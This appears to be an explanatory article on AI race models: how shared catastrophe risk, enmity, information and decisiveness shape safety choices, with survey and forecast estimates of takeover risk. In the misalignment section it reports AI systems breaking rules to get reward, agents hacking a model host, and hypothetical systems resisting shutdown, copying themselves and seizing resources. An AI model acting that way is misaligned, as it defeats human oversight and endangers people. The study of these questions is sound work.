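# AI catastrophe caused by racing as a loss shared by winners and losers

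## What does it mean for both sides of an AI race to share a catastrophe?

An AI race is a contest in which each side can raise its chance of building advanced AI first by spending less time or effort on safety. The sides may be companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or states, usually the United States and China. In an ordinary contest, such as a race for a patent, only the loser bears the loss. In an AI race, the winner's system could escape human control and cause a disaster that would ruin both sides. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of how self-interested competitors would respond to this risk, and they disagree about whether it would restrain them.

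### Why speed and safety compete

A laboratory has limited chips, limited skilled staff and, if a rival is close behind, limited time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's computing power among three uses: serving customers, capability research, which trains stronger models, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. All three run on the same chips, so using more computing power for one leaves less for the others. In Gan's illustrative baseline, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research.

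People are scarce in the same way, because an engineer working on safeguards is not making the next model stronger. In late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and safeguards teams, with more than 100 further employees to follow, UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Careful testing takes weeks or months that a hasty rival can use to get ahead. In the formal model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that follows safety precautions moves at speed 1, and a team that ignores them moves faster. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) calls this delay the "alignment tax", a term used in policy circles.

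The trade is not one for one, because Gan assumes that half of the safety learning at baseline needs no dedicated chips, and because a laboratory that slows down still benefits from a growing stock of hardware. Gan's calibration covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of computing power for capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens that period from 18 months to about 22, and a delay of about four months can still decide a race between close rivals.

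### Misalignment and loss of control

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers meant to give it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways this can happen. Developers may specify an objective that doesn't match what they want. Training may also reward the right behaviour without revealing which goal produced it, and goals that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour once the system is in use. To obtain a reward, current systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. Rendall and colleagues' evidence for this includes the investigations into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

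Loss of control means that people can no longer correct such a system or switch it off. Even without malice, a highly capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources that people need, since more resources help with almost any goal. It would also have reason to resist a shutdown, which would thwart almost any goal, and it might copy itself to other computers or persuade somebody to leave it running. Gan makes the danger rise with capability because a stronger model is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape.

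Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it didn't justify great confidence either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses no such risk. A system could slip out of control without a race, but a race leaves less time and fewer resources for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues therefore add loss of control to two older dangers of arms races, that a rival pulls ahead and that the competition ends in war.

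### Four ways the contest can end

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of a race between two states into a safe win, a safe loss and catastrophe, meaning an outcome ruinous for all. Comparing racing with not racing requires a fourth outcome, an agreed share, in which both sides hold back and divide the benefits of AI that arrives later.

| Outcome | What happens | One side | Its rival |
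|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed share | Both hold back and divide the benefits | Gains a part | Gains a part |
| Safe win | This side comes first and keeps control of its system | Gains most | Falls behind, but survives |
| Safe loss | The rival comes first and keeps control of its system | Falls behind, but survives | Gains most |
| Catastrophe | Whoever built the system loses control of it | Ruined | Ruined |

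Researchers disagree about how bad it would be to lose a race that ends without catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues give a safe win the value 1 and let the winner's advantage range from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The loser may still get some spillover benefits from the winner's technology. Tan puts the loser's payoff at about zero, assuming that the winner would use its system to dominate every domain, including military power. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since several competitors might finish within a short time of each other, or espionage might spread the technology before anyone could monopolise it.

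When both sides share a catastrophe, the winner and the loser of the race suffer the same loss. Gan's model assumes this, so a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, only the team that skips precautions bears the risk, and another team's haste does not endanger a careful team. In the better-known model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, a disaster destroys all the value of the technology.

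A competitor in an AI race can protect itself against a safe loss by getting faster, but it can't protect itself against catastrophe that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally careful sides have even odds of winning, and that whoever wins faces a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. Each side then has a 40 percent chance of a safe win, a 40 percent chance of a safe loss and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If one side gets more chips and its odds of winning rise to 80 percent, its chance of a safe loss falls from 40 to 16 percent. Its chance of catastrophe stays at 20 percent, because the risk is the same whichever side wins. If it had instead reached 80 percent by cutting tests, and this had raised the risk from its own system to 30 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe would rise to 28 percent for both sides.

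### Expected utility and the shape of utility

Economists compare mixtures of outcomes like these by their expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the chooser considers an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a competitor can either have 50 units of resources for certain or toss a coin for 90 units or 10. If utility equals resources, the expected utility of the toss is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50, the same as for the certain option, so the competitor has no reason to prefer either.

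Most people would not treat large stakes this way. Their first units of wealth pay for food and shelter and the later ones for luxuries, so each unit adds less utility than the one before, which makes utility concave. They would therefore do better with the sure 50 units than with the toss, because falling from 50 to 10 would lose them more utility than rising from 50 to 90 would gain them.

Relative risk aversion measures how concave utility is. In the standard family of utility functions, a competitor with resources *x* and relative risk aversion γ has utility *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the natural logarithm of *x* when γ = 1. In both cases, marginal utility is 1/*x*^γ. The table applies three values of γ to the coin toss.

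| Relative risk aversion | Utility of *x* | Value of one more unit at 90, against one more at 10 | Sure amount as good as the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | *x* | The same | 50 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | ln *x* | One ninth | 30 |
| 2 | −1/*x* | One eighty-first | 18 |

With logarithmic utility, equal percentage gains are worth the same, so doubling from 10 to 20 units is as good as doubling from 45 to 90. The average of ln 90 and ln 10 is ln 30, so this competitor would prefer any sure amount above 30 to the toss. An agreed share is like the sure amount, and a race with no risk of catastrophe is like the toss.

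Catastrophe is harder to place on this scale because both ln *x* and −1/*x* fall without limit as *x* approaches zero. If catastrophe meant zero resources, the slightest chance of it would outweigh any prize, and no competitor would race. A model that allows for some risk-taking must therefore assign catastrophe a separate, finite utility, and the choice of that number can greatly affect the results.

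### When the value of a choice depends on the rival

Expected utility ranks the options of a single competitor, but in a race the value of each option depends on what the rival does. Game theory studies this dependence. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The concept identifies which combinations of choices would be stable, but, as Roussel and colleagues point out, it does not predict which choice the other side will make.

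Suppose each side can either race or show restraint, which means slowing down or pausing for safety. A safe win has a utility of 100, an agreed share 50 and a safe loss 0. If both sides show restraint, they get the agreed share without risk. If only one side races, it is certain to come first, but the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. These numbers too are invented, and real restraint would be unlikely to remove all risk.

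Suppose first that catastrophe is no worse than losing, so its utility is also 0. A lone racer then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 = 80, and two racers have 0.7 × 50 = 35 each. In each cell below, the first number belongs to the side choosing the row.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival chooses restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| Race | 80, 0 | 35, 35 |

A side that races gets 80 if its rival shows restraint and 35 if its rival also races. A side that shows restraint gets 50 if its rival does the same and nothing if its rival races. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium and both end up with 35. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have preferred the 50 they could get from mutual restraint.

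If catastrophe has a utility of −200 and everything else stays the same, the lone racer's expected utility falls by 0.2 × 200, from 80 to 40. The side that held back faces the same risk without any prize, so its expected utility is −40. If both sides race, each can expect 35 − 0.3 × 200 = −25.

| Stag hunt | Rival chooses restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 50, 50 | −40, 40 |
| Race | 40, −40 | −25, −25 |

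If one side holds back, the other now does better by holding back too (50) than by racing (40). If one side races, the other still does better by racing (−25) than by holding back (−40). A game with this structure is called a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Roussel and colleagues call it a trust game because both sides want the pause but each fears that the other will exploit it.

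### Two questions about the shared loss

A shared catastrophe can lower the value of racing without changing what competitors do. In the tables above, a worse catastrophe changes the sides' best replies because racing raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 20 percent and then to 30 percent. If the chance were 20 percent whatever either side did, lowering the utility of catastrophe by 200 would subtract 40 units from every cell. Both sides would be worse off, but their incentive to race would be unchanged.

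Tan argues that once a race is under way, the loss from a catastrophe enters both players' payoffs identically and cancels out of the decision whether to wait or deploy. Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a moratorium is in a state's own interest once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the other stakes.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development deliberately. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He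 rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, people's actions can change the chance of catastrophe, though it is harder to say how far one competitor could lower it by acting alone.

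## How does competition lead rivals to accept a risk that none of them wants?

In the previous section's invented games, each side could only race or hold back. Real competitors decide how much testing to skip, based partly on how much they expect their rivals to skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this decision. The model remains in use, and in 2026 Roussel and colleagues used payoffs of the same form for a safe win and a safe loss.

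### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which stands for its talent and resources, and each picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner deploys a system.

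A team gets a utility of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity measures how bad losing is as a fraction of how bad disaster is, both compared with winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 0.4, losing is 40 percent as bad as disaster, and at 1 it is just as bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's safe win.

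Enmity depends as much on the stakes as on hatred. It is high when the two sides are old rivals or when the technology would shift a great deal of power to the winner. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners to build a new fighter jet first, because coming second would do them little harm.

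Enmity also depends on the size of the shared loss, which is part of the divisor. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, losing was as bad as catastrophe, so enmity was 1. In the stag hunt, the worse catastrophe lowered enmity to one third (100 divided by 300). Concave utility can also lower enmity if losing would still leave a competitor with moderate resources.

### When both teams know who is ahead

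Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the team behind (the laggard) can overtake only by setting its own safety below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − *D* to the laggard, because a win pays 1 and comes off safely with that probability. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of a safe loss multiplied by the chance that the leader's system works. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake when

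*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader's expected utility is *s*, so it wants as much safety as possible. But if it went above *D*/*e*, the laggard would overtake it. It therefore settles at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if its advantage is at least *e*. This agrees with the rule in Armstrong and colleagues, who explain that at this point, for the second team, the gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

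They give only the leader's safety level. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the laggard's, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's. At these levels, the two scores are equal and the leader wins by the smallest of margins. If the leader added any safety, it would lose the race. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety a little further, but the win would be worth no more to it than the safe loss it already expects.

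Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.3, that enmity is 0.5 and that both teams begin with complete precautions. The leader would win and get a utility of 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. But the laggard could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would raise its expected utility to almost 0.7. The leader can respond by cutting its own safety slightly, and the laggard can then cut again, in what Armstrong and colleagues describe as a ratchet. It stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.6 and the laggard's to 0.3. The leader still wins, as it would have at the start, but the chance of disaster is now 40 percent, and expected utility has fallen from 1 to 0.6 for the leader and from 0.5 to 0.3 for the laggard. Neither team wanted this risk, but each accepted a little more of it at every step because the alternative was to let the other team win.

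The table shows how the outcome changes with enmity when the leader's advantage stays at 0.3.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster | Expected utility of leader, laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 0.3, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% | 0.6, 0.3 |
| One third | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.9, 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% | 1, 0.7 |

At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing from either a safe loss or a disaster, so it would accept any risk short of certain disaster for a chance to win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety until the laggard could overtake it only by dropping every precaution. The leader would still lose its prize in a disaster, but if it were more careful, it could lose the race to a team that doesn't share that concern.

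Rivals take less risk when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models companies that pledge to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, that the companies pledge half of the profits, and that they consider a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, the pledge lowers the effective enmity to about 0.31. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 then chooses a safety level of 0.96 instead of 0.6. Its expected utility rises from 0.6 to about 0.77, even after it gives away half of its winnings. The calculation assumes that every competitor joins and that the winner keeps its promise, which may be hard to enforce against a company with the most powerful technology in the world.

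### The average risk

The gap in capability between two real teams is rarely known in advance, so Armstrong and colleagues average over many possible races. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *m*, with every value equally likely. When *m* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team can gain less by skipping precautions than it could if *m* were small.

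With two teams, small gaps are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a gap *D* is 2(*m* − *D*)/*m*². The risk at each gap is 1 − *D*/*e* as long as *D* is below *e*, and zero above that. If *m* is at least as large as *e*, the average risk is therefore

∫₀ᵉ (1 − *D*/*e*) × 2(*m* − *D*)/*m*² d*D* = (2/*m*²) × (*me*/2 − *e*²/6) = *e*/*m* − *e*²/(3*m*²).

Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for any number of teams reduces to the same expression for two teams. If *m* is smaller than *e*, the leader is never far enough ahead to be fully safe, and the average risk is 1 − *m*/(3*e*).

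When the importance of capability (*m*) is 1, an enmity (*e*) of 1 gives an average risk of 67 percent, and an enmity of 0.5 gives 42 percent. When *m* is 2, the same enmities give 42 and 23 percent. Only the ratio of *e* to *m* matters here, so halving enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the importance of capability. As *m* approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it might help to steer research towards technical approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, since nobody can do much about the importance of capability within a given approach.

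The model is better evidence about which conditions raise the risk of disaster than about how high that risk is, so these percentages are not forecasts. In the model, a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and a team with complete precautions is certain not to, whereas real safety work probably moves the risk within a much narrower range.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams makes a close race more likely. The average gap between the best team and the second best is *m*/3 with two teams and *m*/6 with five. If capabilities are public, *m* = 2 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 42 to 67 percent.

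The model has two other versions, in which the teams know less. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*m*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*m*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *m*/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1. Extra teams lower safety here because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose haste causes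 the disaster. That gives it less reason to be careful, even without the effect of close gaps.

In the other version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risk. The following averages come from putting numbers into the formulas for all three versions.

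| Teams | *m* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or merely endanger one it was already going to win. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, private knowledge is more dangerous until *m* reaches about 1.67, above which public knowledge is.

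When capability matters a great deal, openness is much riskier than secrecy. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *m* = 10, the average risk is 9.7 percent if capabilities are public and 1.3 percent if they are private. Under secrecy, a reckless team can win only if both teams are weak, which is rare, but under openness the teams only need to be close in capability, which can happen even when both are strong.

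Secrecy also changes the effect of extra teams. When enmity is 0.5 and *m* = 2, the risk of disaster is 44 percent with five teams and 19 percent with two. At *m* = 6, five teams are safer than two, with a risk of 0.5 percent rather than 2.1 percent, because all five are very unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still favour persuading groups to merge, since splitting teams up would help only in special circumstances. Gan cites a newer argument against fragmentation, a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which it shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

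The finding about information is harder to turn into advice. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which is one of their ways to lower enmity. Their model also does not allow for an agreement that each side would have to verify. In another model that Gan cites, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The abstract of the journal version of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), recommends their model as a guide to safer development only if its results hold in more realistic models.

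### Races that luck can decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of a more general race between two states. They keep the same capabilities, safety levels and payoffs, and a disaster harms both states equally, but the state with the lower score can now win by luck. This happens less often the more decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 62 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5 and a 99 percent chance at 50.

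Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state has little reason to cut corners if doing so barely changes its chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states don't know each other's capabilities, risk rises with decisiveness wherever there is any risk at all. When capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is more dangerous than one decided by pure luck. In their simulations of the public case, risk rises steeply with decisiveness at first, then declines slightly once decisiveness passes about 20.

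Luck also weakens the case against openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' main illustration, with *m* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, and states that discover a narrow one sharply cut their precautions. The second effect fades quickly as luck increases, because it depends on a tiny cut being enough to change the winner. A state that privately knows it is weak has a different motive for gambling, and it becomes careful more slowly as luck increases. Even without luck, openness can add little risk. At these settings, their formulas give an average risk of 49.5 percent whether knowledge is public or private.

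The race for the atomic bomb illustrates how decisiveness might change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were far more confident that they could build a bomb, and the United States put speed first. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as growing decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which raised the stakes of losing and might account for much of the change.

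Their example of private information is the race to build intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the idea that a state gambles because it thinks it is losing. But the American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after the mistake had come to light, so fear of being behind can't be the whole explanation. A larger arsenal also isn't necessarily less safe.

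The original model also assumes that only the winner's precautions affect safety, but an AI company that comes second may still run dangerous tests or release a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend on both sides' precautions, with the winner's counting for at least half. The more the loser's precautions count, the less careful both states become, because part of the benefit of a state's own precautions now comes when its rival wins, an outcome the state values at only 1 − *e*. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity (*e*) is 0.9, each state chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's counted, in the version where nobody knows any capability. The original model therefore probably understates the danger.

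The two states may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind it more than autocracies do. A state that minds disaster more takes more care, but it takes less care when its rival is reckless than when its rival is careful.

### When a laggard gambles

In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety once, and neither can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race that lasts for many periods. Two states gradually learn more about a technology, and whoever reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can use it without danger. Before then, a state can deploy an unfinished version. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version of a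 technology it understands well is less risky. A safe win is worth 0, a safe loss −*e* and a disaster −1. These values are one lower than on the earlier scale, so *e* has the same meaning as before.

Suppose two evenly matched states both plan to wait for the safe version. Each has even odds of getting there first, so each expects a utility of −*e*/2, where *e* is enmity. If one state deploys the less risky version early, there is a probability *p* that this ends the race at once, by a win or a disaster, and spares the state its expected loss of *e*/2. There is a smaller probability *d* that it causes a disaster, which is a loss of 1. Deploying early is therefore the better choice for that state if *pe*/2 is greater than *d*. In one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, *d* is 1 percent. If *p* were 12 percent, the two states would wait only if enmity were no higher than about 0.17.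 A modest dislike of losing is enough to make patient, evenly matched states take a risk they could have avoided by waiting.

A state that has fallen behind will probably lose if it waits, so ending the race early would spare it more than half of *e*. But it also knows less, which makes anything it deploys more dangerous. In the same illustration, its version carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, against 1 percent for the less risky version that tied states would use. The lagging state therefore waits when enmity is moderate and deploys when enmity is high, provided that its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of success.

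A close race can be more or less dangerous than an uneven one, depending on the rivals' enmity and the laggard's capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, the danger is greatest when the teams are level, because safety then falls to zero. Stafford and colleagues agree that a tie is riskier than a gap when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to compete, but they find a tie safer when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. A state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and it has a fair chance of winning if it waits. Stafford and colleagues compare the three cases to a foot race. Runners who are level won't risk being caught cheating, runners far behind give up, and runners slightly behind know they can win only by cutting the corner.

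Experimental evidence gives some support to this account of the laggard's motive. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Fear of falling behind, early momentum and the opponent's behaviour all contributed to unsafe choices, so participants' attitudes to risk were not the only cause. The behaviour of people in an idealised game is weak evidence about governments, but the result makes it less likely that the laggard's recklessness is just a product of assuming perfectly calculating players.

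The prospect of a shared disaster can even give the leader a reason to hurry. If the laggard is about to deploy something dangerous, the leader can prevent this by winning first, and may accept some risk of its own to do so. This motive disappears when a disaster harms only the side that caused it, as in the company race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Stafford and colleagues also tried that variation, and their findings about laggards still held, because the wish to win was enough to make them gamble.

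Their model also shows how safety research can increase the danger. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, one state starts ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything unless the one behind catches up, and even then they use only the less risky version. If the risk is below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. So if researchers reduce the risk of each such deployment from 21 to 16 percent, the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent, based on a calculation using the model's rules and the paper's numbers. A large enough improvement would still help, because further safety gains reduce the overall risk once both states are deploying their most powerful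 versions.

Stafford and colleagues always look at the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster, so rivals that fail to coordinate on it could face a higher risk than these figures. Changing the gap between the states or the safety of the technology can raise or lower the risk, depending on the circumstances. In their results, however, greater enmity either raises the lowest achievable risk or leaves it unchanged. They therefore suggest that outside powers consider building trust between the rivals before helping one of them catch up or pull further ahead.

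## How much does racing add to the probability of catastrophe?

The decision to race depends on how much racing adds to the probability of catastrophe, because a risk that is the same either way gives a competitor no reason to slow down. If that probability is 30 percent when both sides race and 25 percent when both hold back, racing adds 5 percentage points. The other 25 points may be a reason not to build advanced AI at all.

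The added risk also depends on whether one side slows down or both do. One side acting alone can remove less risk than both can together, because much of the danger remains if its rival keeps racing. In either case, racing can't add more risk than the race carries in total. Someone who puts the risk of a race at 5 percent can attribute at most 5 percentage points to racing.

### Surveys of AI researchers

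Roussel and colleagues and Gan both refer to the largest survey of AI researchers as of 2023. Its results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). The respondents were 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. The survey had three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent saw at most one.

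| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction from loss of control should not be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. The same gap appeared in the 2022 survey, so the wording is a more likely cause than chance. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked.

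The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Prominent researchers differ even more. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). If LeCun is right, racing adds almost nothing to the probability of catastrophe.

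That paper's survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, which might explain some of the low estimates. Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers. But people who already consider the risk high are more likely to study it, so the pattern doesn't show which group is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

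None of these questions was about a race. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that every project changed speed equally. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Some of those who wanted faster progress may have thought it riskier but worth the risk, so the answers are not estimates of added risk, but they do show that researchers in 2023 were far from agreeing that a general slowdown would be good.

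For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks for 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic mitigations. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, but only five with mitigations. Such a comparison can show what a change of policy would achieve, but this one is between levels of mitigation, which may have little to do with the speed of AI development. Its definition of "catastrophic" also includes any financial loss above 100 billion dollars.

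### Estimates for a race and for an alternative

A few authors have estimated the risk both for a race and for a slower pace. The estimate that matters most for the models comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Like Gan's calibration, it covers the takeoff period, from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. In the group's worked example, three leading companies at full speed would get through this period in a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

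Under the alternative, a safety-case regime, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk in advance, and the government would cap it. The group supposes this could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Each company would still run an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

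These numbers come from the group itself, not a survey. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the numbers "for the sake of example". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo also considers loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions. He helped build the group's forecasting model, so his view isn't independent support for the 75 percent.

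Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the same figure earlier. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 75 percent with almost no safety effort, and at 7 percent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and a slow takeoff. The two cases differ in effort as well as speed, so the gap between them overstates the risk that speed alone would add.

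Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a state that races and none for a state that pauses completely. They justify the 15 percent with surveys, including one by Grace and colleagues in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those respondents were estimating the total risk from AI. By setting the risk of a pause at zero, Roussel and colleagues treat all of that risk as added by racing.

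| Source | Risk in the faster case | Slower case | Risk in the slower case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 75% | Ceiling on each company's risk | 40% | 35 points |
| Greenblatt | 75% | Ten years of international cooperation | 7% | 68 points |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% | Complete pause | 0% | 15 points |

Estimates of how much racing adds to the probability of catastrophe differ partly because they compare racing with different alternatives. A ceiling on risk would delay AI only for as long as the American lead over China allows, while international cooperation could delay it for a decade.

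### Danger that changes over time

Gan takes the 75 and 40 percent figures from the worked example and asks how much of the risk comes from competition. His model follows three laboratories through the takeoff period. He measures the danger at any moment as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has yet occurred. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard *H* corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

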